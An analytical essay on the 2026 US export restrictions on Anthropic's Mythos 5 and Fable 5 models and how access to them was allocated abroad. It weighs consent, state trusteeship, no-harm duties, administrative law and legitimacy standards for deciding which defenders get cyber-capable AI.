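The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic tested the method and concluded that several weaker models already on the market could produce the same results (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If that is right, the order kept little from foreigners that they couldn't get elsewhere, at least with this method. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and a senior official said that the company's response to the concern had damaged the government's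 trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried in the South China Morning Post, gave a broader reason, which was officials' fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such models. That fear could justify excluding some foreigners, and distrust of Anthropic's safeguards could justify withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone. Neither explains why access should depend on US citizenship, a rule that excluded Australia's cyber defenders along with Russian spies. In an emergency, such a crude rule may be excusable for a few days, until officials have time to write a better one.

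The government did draw a new line two weeks later, and it again favoured Americans.

| Date in 2026 | In the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models | Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations | Both models remain off |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Fable 5 returns to the public, but Glasswing members are still waiting for Mythos 5 |
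| 10 September | | The European Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it remained unclear which organisations they were. The public also didn't know how the government chose them, just as it hadn't known how Anthropic chose among candidates in April.

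Reports differ on how long the ban lasted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a dispute of about two weeks, while a November news report put the ban at a couple of months. According to Anthropic's dates, the controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after the directive. Organisations abroad waited much longer for Mythos 5.

The earlier arrangement did not return when the controls ended. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement. Anthropic promised US officials early access to new models and their safeguards. The government's new role also extended beyond its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and given the authorities details of its first users, though it said this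 kind of process should not become the long-term default.

### What happened to access in Europe and Australia

Many reports used "Mythos" for both Mythos 5 and the older Mythos Preview. The directive covered Mythos 5. The government had not explicitly mentioned Mythos Preview, which most Glasswing members had been using. Techzine, a European technology site, relayed a Bloomberg report that some of the roughly 200 participating organisations could still use the older model. One of them, the industrial security company Dragos, confirmed this publicly, but that doesn't establish that all 200 kept access.

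Australia's security agencies and some critical infrastructure operators received Mythos Preview at the start of June. Two weeks later, Information Age reported that the US government had "pulled the plug". It is unclear whether Anthropic withdrew Mythos Preview, the older model, from Australians as a precaution or the reporter confused it with Mythos 5. In July the magazine reported that the agencies had not regained Mythos, again without specifying which model.

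The confusion lasted into November. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* described the agencies as "initially" barred, although they had received access before the ban. It gave no date for the return of their access. By December Australian organisations could apply through Anthropic's ordinary tiers, but that alone does not show that the agencies had Mythos 5.

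SiliconANGLE relayed a report in June that ENISA had received access, but the agency had only been invited, and after the directive it learned that it could no longer accept. On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to an AFP story in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

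That was about three months after Anthropic's promise, and more than two months after the controls ended. The Dutch site Tweakers pointed out in *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* that nobody had explained the second part of the delay. Anthropic had said at the end of June that it was coordinating with the US government on access for international partners, so either of them may have caused the delay, and Europeans would not have known which one to complain to. In November Help Net Security reported that ENISA was still evaluating AI's impact before including it in its threat assessment, so the value of the access for Europeans remained uncertain.

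### Whether American voters had authorised this

The ban mostly withheld help. ENISA had never had Mythos 5, so the order did not reduce its ability to protect Europeans. The US government did not need authority over Europeans to refuse them a tool, but because Anthropic was willing to provide it, the government owed them a better reason than their nationality. Any Australian team that lost a model it was already using has a somewhat stronger complaint, but two weeks is too short for many teams to have come to depend on it.

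The approval of 26 June did more to create risks abroad than the ban, although the ban caused the outcry. For a time, only American organisations chosen with the government's approval could use Mythos 5 to search for flaws. Any resulting patches exposed people in every country who installed them late. The selective return is therefore a better example of one country's officials deciding how much danger people in other countries face.

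American voters may not have authorised the order even at home. Congress gave the Commerce Department its main powers over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which covers a separate rule on chips, cites the department's earlier guidance that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Someone who uses Mythos online likewise receives only its answers, not the model. The comparison isn't exact, since an answer can contain an exploit, which is software, but it leaves doubt about whether Congress meant to cover online access to a model.

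Anthropic made a related complaint. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. A statute would strengthen the government's mandate over the company without giving people abroad any part in the decision.

American voters at least have a remedy. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) records that the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said that AI had been "on the ballot" and thought it wrong to have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Voters had many other reasons for choosing the Democrats, so the result is weak evidence of their views on Mythos. But an American who agreed with Trahan could vote for her party, while an Australian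 had to rely on American voters to do so. Peruvians had less reason for hope, because Trahan was arguing on behalf of allies.

### When other governments agree

If American voters can't authorise risks to Peruvians, perhaps Peru's own government can. Much of international law works like this, with states agreeing to treaties on behalf of their citizens. If Peruvians authorise their government and it agrees to an arrangement with the US government or Anthropic, then Peruvians have indirectly authorised the arrangement. This would avoid the need for a worldwide vote.

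Each government can consent only for its own people. Suppose the United States and Australia agree on which defenders get access, and the resulting patches expose clinics in Indonesia to attack. The agreement may be fair to Australians, but Indonesia hasn't consented to it.

A government can also accept access for itself without approving how access is allocated to others. In its talks about ENISA, the EU sought access for its own agency. Accepting that access didn't commit the EU to the view that Anthropic or the Commerce Department should decide who else got the model.

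Consent can also fail if the public doesn't know about it. iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia* reports that Anthropic would not name the Australian organisations it admitted in June, though they could disclose their own membership. The home affairs minister's office also declined to give details, according to a press article summarised in *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament. Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of organisations with the model would show thieves where to steal it. But a government could disclose whether it had any part in choosing the organisations, and what it promised in return, without naming them. Otherwise, voters can't hold it responsible for either.

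In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane raise more basic doubts about consent. They point out that many governments are undemocratic and violate their own people's rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on by consenting. They also argue that weak states may consent only because strong ones have made the consequences of refusing too severe.

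Suppose a dictator gives his state's consent to the American access rules in exchange for a restricted model, which his security service can use to break into the opposition's phones. The country's people are then worse off than if he had not consented, and it would be a mistake to treat his consent as theirs. A company can still help protect their hospitals without his permission by giving model access to the firms that make the hospitals' software.

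Even when a small state isn't pressured into an access arrangement, its agreement is poor evidence that it accepts the risks, because refusing wouldn't avoid them. A state that rejects a treaty normally stays as it was. If it rejects an extradition treaty, for instance, it doesn't have to hand anyone over. But a state that rejects an access arrangement still runs widely used software such as Windows, which others could use the AI to attack, so it gives up its share of the benefits and still faces all of the risks.

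The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks international decisions should rest mainly on agreement between states. In *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions* (2010), he argues that states remain the best means of keeping those in power accountable to ordinary people. A global electorate would lack the parties, media and associations that help citizens understand what is at stake and hold politicians to account. Countries also have very different stakes in global decisions, which makes giving everyone an equal vote less appropriate.

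Christiano therefore defends a fair association of states in which governments represent their people and strong states don't exploit the weak in negotiations. But in *Climate Change and State Consent* (2015), he argues that states have a duty to cooperate on urgent problems that none can solve alone, so a state needs a good reason to reject a fair agreement.

Neither Buchanan's view nor Christiano's implies that a few allied governments' acceptance of Mythos in 2026 justifies the risks to everyone else. Buchanan objects to the consent that governments actually give, while Christiano defends consent under conditions that rarely hold. They differ more on the remedy. Christiano's view suggests making negotiations between states fairer, whereas Buchanan would judge an arrangement largely by other standards, such as whether it respects basic rights and gives outsiders the information they need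 to criticise it.

For negotiations to be fairer, a small state's refusal would have to affect the outcome. For example, a treaty could let a group of small states delay the publication of certain patches for a few days while their hospitals prepare. That would give the states something to bargain with, though the treaty would have to keep the details of the flaws from governments that might exploit them.

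### When Washington was among the last to know

In January 2018 the US government had much the same complaint that other governments had in 2026. Several teams of researchers, including one at Google, had discovered Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that let one program read another's private data. Most of the world's computers had at least one of these flaws. Google had warned Intel and other chip makers in June 2017, and the chip makers prepared fixes in secret with some large customers until the news leaked in early January.

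Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned about the flaws from the news. The newspaper reported no evidence that anyone had misused the early warnings, though a former employee of the US National Security Agency thought it almost certain that Beijing had learned of them.

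Intel's choice to warn Lenovo and Alibaba made technical sense. Lenovo had to supply updates to people who owned its computers, and Alibaba ran one of the world's largest cloud services. An official in Washington couldn't repair a processor and would have been one more person who might leak the secret. Government agencies also used these processors, and with a warning they could have protected their most sensitive systems sooner. That is the best argument for telling Washington, but it applies equally to agencies in Canberra or Lima, so it supports warning every government that can keep a secret rather than putting Washington first.

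Giving Washington priority would need a different basis, such as Intel being an American company under American law. That gives US officials a claim on Intel that other governments lack, but it doesn't weaken anyone else's reasons for wanting a warning. Critics of Intel who thought their own government deserved to know because its systems were at risk should have had some sympathy for ENISA in June 2026.

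Intel chose whom to warn mostly by who could carry out repairs, which put some foreign companies ahead of its own government. The Commerce Department's approvals in June 2026 all went to US organisations. Under either method, most of the world's governments find out at the same time as criminals. Intel's method is better for people abroad on technical grounds, because it reaches foreign suppliers whose customers need the repair. However, it has become riskier because, under China's two-day reporting rule, which dates from 2021, a warning to a Chinese supplier could soon reach the Chinese government.

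### Alignment, coordination and digital sovereignty

Most governments cannot give orders to an American AI company or build an equivalent model. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published by the London research institute Chatham House, describes two options for middle powers, which are states with some international influence that are not superpowers. They can align with the United States or China, or coordinate with one another.

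Alignment means offering a superpower's companies things like data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access or help with infrastructure. The argument for it is that the next model as capable as Mythos is unlikely to come from anywhere else. Alignment seems to get a country better access than most, without giving it a right to keep that access. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos Preview in April, when few governments had access to anything similar. But Chatham House warned that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and nine days later the US government barred even its closest allies from Mythos 5.

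Chatham House prefers coordination. Britain, Japan, Kenya, the EU and other governments already share information about AI risks through a network, and they could also use it to share warnings and send teams to help after an attack. Members could negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, since the companies want customers to trust them and have an interest in preventing widespread disruption. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for use in a crisis.

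An invented example shows the promise and weakness of a bloc. Ten countries each provide 2% of a company's revenue, and the company would give up as much as 12% to keep full control over access. One country that threatens to leave puts only 2% at risk and achieves nothing. If seven threaten to leave together, they put 14% at risk, and the company would have to give them a share in the decision. Its best response is to offer four of the ten early access in separate deals, because the other six provide only 12%, which the company is willing to lose. Each of the four may be glad of its deal, but together they have ended everyone's chance of a lasting say, so alignment and coordination can undermine each other.

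A bloc would also need other means of influencing the US government, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's sales. Its members could use trade or intelligence cooperation, but they rely on these too. After the ban, the Australian Signals Directorate said it remained committed to its longstanding collaboration with the US government. If a bloc wins access only for its own members, countries outside it gain nothing, even though they run the same software.

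Digital sovereignty, a more ambitious goal, means that a country can run and protect its essential computer systems without depending on decisions made abroad. The ban prompted many calls for it. *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, cites the shutdown as proof that a foreign government could withdraw the best models "without recourse". Contracts offer little protection, as Solicitors Journal (2026) explains, because many AI companies' standard terms let them suspend a service when the law requires it, and often require the customer to keep paying.

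Britain has set up a fund for domestic AI companies, and the European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign suppliers. Solicitors Journal questions whether laws and subsidies can create a thriving European industry this late, and notes that US controls on exporting strong encryption failed in the 1990s once the software was freely available. Access to Mythos is easier to control because customers use it through a provider rather than owning a copy. But freely downloadable models keep improving, so a country may eventually get similar capabilities without building its own models.

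The United States can also make it harder for other countries to build their own models. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the United States has since 19 November required licences for more exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which it considers likely routes for diverting chips to other countries. Although this isn't a ban, it weakens the argument, borrowed from Nozick's example of a researcher with a cure, that other countries are free to develop their own equivalent of Mythos.

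Sovereignty would also solve only part of the problem. If Australia had its own model, no foreign official could switch it off, but patches from California would still expose an Australian clinic that installed them late. Australia would also face the same questions about its own decisions, because it would be choosing which defenders could use the model, and that choice would affect people in Fiji and New Zealand who can't vote in Australian elections.

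A more modest aim is to depend on others but keep some leverage over them. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, a US research organisation, calls this "managed interdependence" in Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Countries would use several suppliers and strengthen their position in the production of new technologies. In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the British government, said the goal was to have technologies "that no one else can do without". The Lowy Institute article makes a similar case for Australia, which has critical minerals and valuable data.

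This is sensible advice for countries that have something to trade. Peru might be able to bargain for protection because it has copper, which data centres need in large amounts. A country with no such resource has little to offer in return, though its patients are in just as much danger when a hospital's computers fail.

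## Duties to outsiders that do not require giving them a vote

A country with nothing to trade can still make demands on the people who decide about access, because some duties don't depend on getting something in return. A family living next to a chemical plant has no vote on its board, but the law limits what the plant may release, entitles the family to a warning after a leak and makes the owners pay for damage. If the planning office rejects the family's application to extend their house, it has to explain why and let them appeal. If duties like these could protect outsiders affected by access decisions, the difficulties of a worldwide vote might not matter much.

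### Limits and compensation

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that ideally almost everyone would vote on almost everything. Since this is impossible, he also considers alternatives. A group could restrict itself to decisions that affect only its own members, or it could keep making decisions that affect others and compensate them under a body of law that the whole world has agreed on.

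Taken literally, the restriction would have ended Project Glasswing. Anthropic could have used Mythos on code that runs only on its own servers, but it could not have given Microsoft access to the model, because Microsoft's patches change the security of people in nearly every country. That would have hurt everyone who installs patches promptly. A milder restriction would let the company choose the model's users but limit what the company may do to other people. *Defining the demos* (2012) supports this approach. It argues that democrats should focus on the limits on what may be done rather than on who decides. In an access programme, one such limit might forbid partners to publish a patch for hospital software without first warning hospitals.

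A duty to compensate lets the decider go ahead but makes it pay for the damage. In the invented example of countries A and B, suppose each machine-week of exposure costs its victims one dollar on average. If the chance q that attackers would have found the flaw anyway is 33%, an early patch saves A about $9 million and costs B about $3 million. In a vote weighted by stakes, B would lose and get nothing. Under a duty to compensate, A could pay B $3 million and still benefit. If q is 25%, the patch saves A less than $6 million and costs B about $11 million. A company that had to cover B's loss would have a good reason to wait, or to help B install patches faster.

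Victims would struggle to get compensation. A hospital would have to show that criminals learned of the flaw from the patch and would not have found it otherwise. The criminals, who deserve most of the blame, rarely pay. Money also does little for a patient who died because a ward's computers failed. And because compensation is only for harm, it offers nothing to a hospital whose only complaint is that a company refused to help it.

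### States as trustees

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti gives a fuller account of what states owe people abroad. He compares a modern state to the owner of a small flat in a crowded tower of two hundred families, none of whom can move out. In the past, a state was more like a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts. The owner of a flat may put their own children first, but can't knock down a supporting wall without considering the effect upstairs.

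A trustee is someone who holds power for other people's benefit. Benvenisti argues that governments are trustees for humanity as well as for their own citizens, on three grounds:

- **Self-determination.** Peoples have a right to govern themselves, but if each state exercises that right with no regard for the others, people lose control over their own lives.
- **Equal worth.** Governments must recognise that everyone matters equally, so they have to justify treating foreigners differently.
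- **The shared earth.** The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for its own use owes the others an explanation.

The argument from self-determination fits access decisions best. Peru could pass excellent laws on hospital safety and still fail to protect its patients because of a choice made in Washington. The argument from the shared earth fits badly because Mythos is a product that Anthropic built, unlike the earth, which nobody made.

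Benvenisti derives some minimal duties from these grounds. A government whose policy may affect foreigners must take their interests into account, give them a voice in the decision, and accommodate them where the state loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some losses. It must also be accountable to them to some degree. These duties hold even if other governments don't do the same, and they apply to legislatures and courts as well as ministers. A government may still give priority to its own citizens if it has good reasons.

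By this standard, the US government could have reserved scarce places for American hospitals in June 2026. But before barring all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, it should have considered how the ban would affect them and heard from them, or done both soon afterwards if there really was no time. It should also have told them why it based the ban on citizenship.

Read strictly, a duty to accommodate foreigners only when doing so has no downside would almost never apply. Telling foreign hospitals the date of an important patch takes little effort, but every extra recipient makes a leak slightly more likely, so an official who wanted to refuse could always find some downside. The duties to listen and explain are harder to escape, because an official who claims that a warning is too dangerous to share has to make that claim to people who can dispute it.

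It is uncertain how much of this is law. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, published a *Final Report Summary* of a trusteeship project that included Benvenisti's article. The summary claims the project demonstrated that the law already imposes such duties on states. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports the theory in several respects, including its claim that states are responsible to more than their own people. But the court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations, and advisory opinions don't bind states. Benvenisti is also assessing support for his own theory, so his reading may not be neutral.

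### Smoke, mines and software flaws

Some duties to foreigners have a firmer legal basis. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. The farmers there had no vote in Canada, and the smelter belonged to a private company. The two governments took the dispute to a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal made Canada pay compensation and imposed controls on the smelter.

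Lawyers call the principle behind the Trail Smelter ruling the no-harm rule. It binds states, but it can make a government answer for a private company, which is what outsiders would want in Anthropic's case. But the fumes at Trail caused the damage directly, while a patch leads to damage only if a criminal studies it and then attacks someone who hasn't installed it. Clear and convincing evidence of that whole chain would be very hard to find.

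The Corfu Channel case is a closer match. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because the Albanian authorities must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court also said that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Someone who patches late is in a similar position to those sailors, because others know about a danger and could warn them. The analogy is weaker on territory, because the mines lay in Albania's own waters while a flaw in Windows exists on machines everywhere.

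States disagree about whether this duty, usually called due diligence, binds them in cyberspace. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 guide by independent experts to how international law applies there, concludes that it does. France, Germany and the Netherlands have taken the same view, while the United States, Britain and Israel have doubted that the rule is binding. The US position matters a great deal here because the US government is the one that takes part in access decisions.

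Even in the experts' view, the duty is narrow. A state has to act if it knows that someone is using its territory for a seriously harmful operation against another state, but the experts rejected a general duty to prevent such operations in advance. If US officials knew that criminals were attacking a hospital in Lima from servers in Virginia, they might have to stop the attack, but they would not have to let the hospital use Mythos.

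States have agreed on voluntary norms for some matters on which they couldn't agree on law. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, endorsed eleven such norms, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow their guidance. Under one norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. Under another, they should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. An official in Lima could cite both norms in a letter to Washington but could not enforce them in court. The norm on vulnerabilities also doesn't specify how early other states should learn of a remedy, and it covers information about flaws but not the tools that find them.

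All these rules and norms address states. The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not binding law. Under the principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms, and should try to prevent harms linked to its products through its business partners. It should look for such harms in advance, consult the people who might be harmed, and help repair any harms it caused or contributed to.

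Anthropic's arrangements with Microsoft and Google are business relationships of this kind. If the resulting patches endanger hospitals that install them late, Anthropic should study the risk and talk to such hospitals, whether or not they are its customers. Refusing access does not in itself breach the principles, because they require companies to respect people's rights, not to help everyone whose rights are in danger. A refusal could breach them if it were discriminatory, for example if a company turned a hospital away because of its staff's religion.

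### Notice, reasons and review

Except in cases of discrimination, none of these rules entitles a rejected applicant even to an explanation. Within states, administrative law normally requires an office that refuses someone a licence to follow published rules, hear the applicant, give reasons and accept review by a court. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, argued that similar requirements were starting to apply to decisions that cross borders, including some by private bodies. They described the field as embryonic, and partly as a project they wanted to advance.

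One of their main examples is a dispute about shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles in the way American rules required. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 its Appellate Body objected, among other things, that US officials had given the exporting countries no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer the arguments against them. The US government changed its procedures and agreed to accept other methods of protecting turtles if they worked as well. In 2001 the Appellate Body let the revised ban stand. The exporters got a more flexible rule by being heard, without having a vote on US policy.

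Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon (2017) find in *The Law of Strangers* that such concern for outsiders has played a significant role in WTO rulings since 1995.

Other bodies have given outsiders a hearing too. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that fights money laundering, let non-member states comment before it listed them as uncooperative. The World Anti-Doping Code requires sports bodies to give athletes a hearing and written reasons before punishing them, and it lets athletes appeal to a separate court of arbitration. International sports bodies accepted such standards partly because national courts would not otherwise have recognised their decisions.

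Access decisions may not belong in this group. A shop that turns away a customer doesn't have to hold a hearing, and national law usually treats private bodies as clubs unless a government has delegated power to them. Kingsbury and colleagues only "cautiously" extend their approach to some private bodies with regulatory functions, such as those that set product standards. Anthropic is more like the shop because it sells a service, but it also sorts the world's software defenders into tiers and makes decisions about the highest tier with the US government. If officials help decide an application, they should still be bound by their ordinary duties, even when the company issues the decision.

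Kingsbury and colleagues say that people who are denied a required licence should generally get a hearing, specific reasons and the possibility of independent review. Under export controls, however, the seller typically needs the licence, so a foreign hospital trying to buy the product is only a third party. Kingsbury and colleagues accept that third parties may have rights too, but don't settle which ones.

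Governments are most likely to resist these duties on national security grounds, and Kingsbury and colleagues note that lower standards are common in that area. Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the statute that normally lets people challenge US agencies in court. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed reasons for a refusal could show a criminal posing as a hospital which documents to forge next time. But security doesn't rule out every safeguard. Even the UN Security Council came to require some justification, at least internally, from a state that wants it to freeze a terrorism suspect's assets.

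### A hospital network without access

Suppose a network of twelve hospitals in Malawi applies for Anthropic's highest tier of access. It wants to use Mythos to run test attacks on a copy of the system that controls its oxygen supply. The network has 3,000 computers and five people to look after them. Three months later, after a review that involved US officials, Anthropic sends a one-line refusal. The network could ask for five things.

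| What the network could ask for | Duties that support it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Transparency under global administrative law | Anthropic publishes its own requirements, but its rules do not state the standard US officials apply |
| A reasoned answer | Global administrative law; trusteeship, for the US government's part | Depends on the company and the officials |
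| An appeal | Review under global administrative law | The network can apply again after seven days, to the same company |
| Early warning of patches | The duty to warn in Corfu Channel, by analogy; the UN norm; the Guiding Principles | In practice voluntary |
| Help installing patches | The Guiding Principles, if the company contributed to the danger; trusteeship, in a catastrophe | Voluntary |

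Published criteria would have saved the network time. If it had known that testers need a laboratory cut off from the internet, it could have hired an approved testing firm at the start.

A reasoned answer would let the hospital network correct or contest the refusal, but only if the reasons are of the right kind. Pettit (2004), in *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, observes that public policy debate produces considerations that everyone accepts as relevant, even if they disagree about how much weight to give them. The danger that thieves could use the network's accounts to reach the model is one such consideration. The hospitals' directors may think Anthropic exaggerates it, but they can't call it irrelevant. If the reason is that American hospitals come first, the directors have no cause to accept it unless places are scarce, and even then they could ask why an American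 hospital with less at stake should be ahead of them.

An appeal would help most if the refusal rested on a mistake, such as a reviewer confusing the network with a similarly named company under US sanctions. If the network applied again to the same office, the office might repeat the mistake, whereas someone new to the case would be more likely to spot it. If the facts were right and the criteria fair, the refusal would stand, but the network would at least know that the refusal had not been careless or arbitrary.

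The network could ask for early warning even if the refusal was correct, because other organisations' patches create a danger for it. A warning could give the date and the affected product without describing the flaw. Microsoft used to publish such notices for everyone a few days before its monthly updates, but since January 2015 it has given them only to premium customers and organisations in its security programmes. Advance notice is therefore feasible, though it might be riskier now that attackers also have AI tools.

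The formula from the two-country example gives a rough estimate of how much these measures reduce exposure. If the network's share of unpatched computers halves every four weeks, each patch leaves it with about 17,300 machine-weeks of exposure. If a warning lets the staff update the 600 most important computers on the day the patch comes out, this total falls by a fifth. If visiting technicians instead cut the halving time to one week, it falls by three quarters.

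Access to Mythos would not speed up the installation of patches. Mythos might find flaws in the oxygen system that nobody else is looking for, and one of those could be more dangerous than all the late patches combined. But with five overworked staff, the network could well gain more from the technicians than from the model. The directors can best judge which they need, so a company that wants to help should ask them before deciding what to send.

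### Who judges whether deciders have done their duty

Everything in the table still depends on what people in California and Washington choose to do, so people abroad could be treated well for years and still have no assurance that it would continue. Anthropic could send technicians this year and stop next year. US officials could decide that they had given foreign hospitals' interests proper weight, and nobody in Malawi could check whether they had.

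This objection has some historical basis. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers that were carving up Africa declared their concern for the "moral and material well-being of the indigenous populations", who had no representatives there. The League of Nations later used the language of trusteeship to justify a new form of colonial rule. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, discusses this record and keeps the term "trusteeship" partly because its history is a warning. In Benvenisti's version, trusteeship limits what powerful states may do and does not license them to run other people's affairs.

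Benvenisti writes that "we should not trust our trustees", since trustees can abuse their power. He argues that trustees must prove they are serving the people concerned, and that those people need effective ways to monitor them. He also objects to schemes that help the poor but treat them as objects rather than agents. On this view, a duty to outsiders is incomplete unless someone outside the government or company can check whether it has been fulfilled.

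Outside review would improve the Malawian network's position even if the network never asked for a review. A selector who knows that an independent person may read the file has a reason to record the facts accurately and treat similar applicants alike. This works only if the reviewer can see the evidence and does not owe their job to the selector. A reviewer with security clearance could examine secret reasons without revealing them to the applicant.

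The power to change the decision matters too. People harmed by a World Bank-funded project can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, as Kingsbury and colleagues describe. The panel can publish findings and make recommendations, but it can't halt or alter a project, and it generally judges projects only by the Bank's own policies. A complaint may embarrass the Bank into acting, but the Bank makes the final decision.

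The WTO's Appellate Body could make binding rulings, even against the United States, but only while WTO members kept it running. The US government blocked the appointment of new judges, and in December 2019 the body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals. Goodin claimed in his 2010 article on global democracy that once rulers become accountable to others, the circle of people they answer to almost never shrinks. The Appellate Body's loss of its quorum is evidence against that claim, or at least suggests that a powerful state can escape a court that depends on its cooperation.

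Reviewers also usually have to apply the criteria they are given. If Anthropic made its figure of 100 million people affected by an attack a strict requirement, even an honest and independent reviewer would have to uphold the refusal of a network that serves two million Malawians. The review might even do harm by making an unfair rule look respectable. Kingsbury and colleagues recognise a similar risk, that treating global power as administration will help to legitimate those who already hold it.

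Outsiders would need to take part in writing the rule to change it. The Basle Committee, where central banks coordinate their rules for commercial banks, published drafts of its new capital requirements, invited comments and gave reasons for its revisions. An AI company could do the same with its access criteria, and hospitals that will never apply could then argue that reach is a poor measure of need. However, Kingsbury and colleagues found that such bodies rarely granted rights to participate in rule-making. Even if an AI company invited comments, well-funded banks and software suppliers would probably send more than hospitals in Malawi.

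Even a fair procedure would leave some choices open. Suppose one place remains in an access program, and a hospital network in Malawi and a payment system in Kenya both meet the criteria. The selectors can consider and hear both applicants and explain their choice to the loser, and an independent reviewer can confirm that they did so honestly. But these steps don't settle whether hospitals should come before payment systems, or justify having a company in California rank them.

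## Global arrangements that could answer to those affected

The choice between the Malawian hospital network and the Kenyan payment system, which has 40 million users, could be made by the company that owns the model, a group of allied governments, a UN agency, a council of the groups at risk, or people chosen by lottery from around the world. All of these would have faults, so they should be compared against a standard that an imperfect institution can meet.

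### A standard below perfect justice

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies like the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which issue rules and penalise states that break them without being governments. On their account, a legitimate body has the right to rule, meaning that it may make rules and others have a reason to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular rule.

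They set the bar below justice on purpose. People disagree too much about global justice to agree on which institutions are just, and anyone who withheld support until a just one came along would have nothing with which to make the world fairer in the meantime. They ask for three things:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence.
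- **Comparative benefit.** It provides something people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of switching.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its declared procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme for Iraq failed here, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

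An institution has a stronger claim to support the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. If the alternative is bad enough, even an institution that lacks integrity may temporarily qualify for support.

Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution must do something merely because it has the means and nobody else is doing it. An access programme therefore doesn't violate Malawians' rights just by failing to help them. It would come closer to violating them if its partners knowingly exposed hospitals to attack and never warned the hospitals.

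Outsiders can seldom check any of this for themselves, so Buchanan and Keohane add a requirement of transparency. If an institution persistently withholds the information people need to judge it, they may presume that it is illegitimate, just as a buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with a used car if the dealer won't let a mechanic look at it. Secrecy can sometimes be justified, and the details of unrepaired flaws are an obvious example. It is much harder to justify keeping the method for ranking applicants secret.

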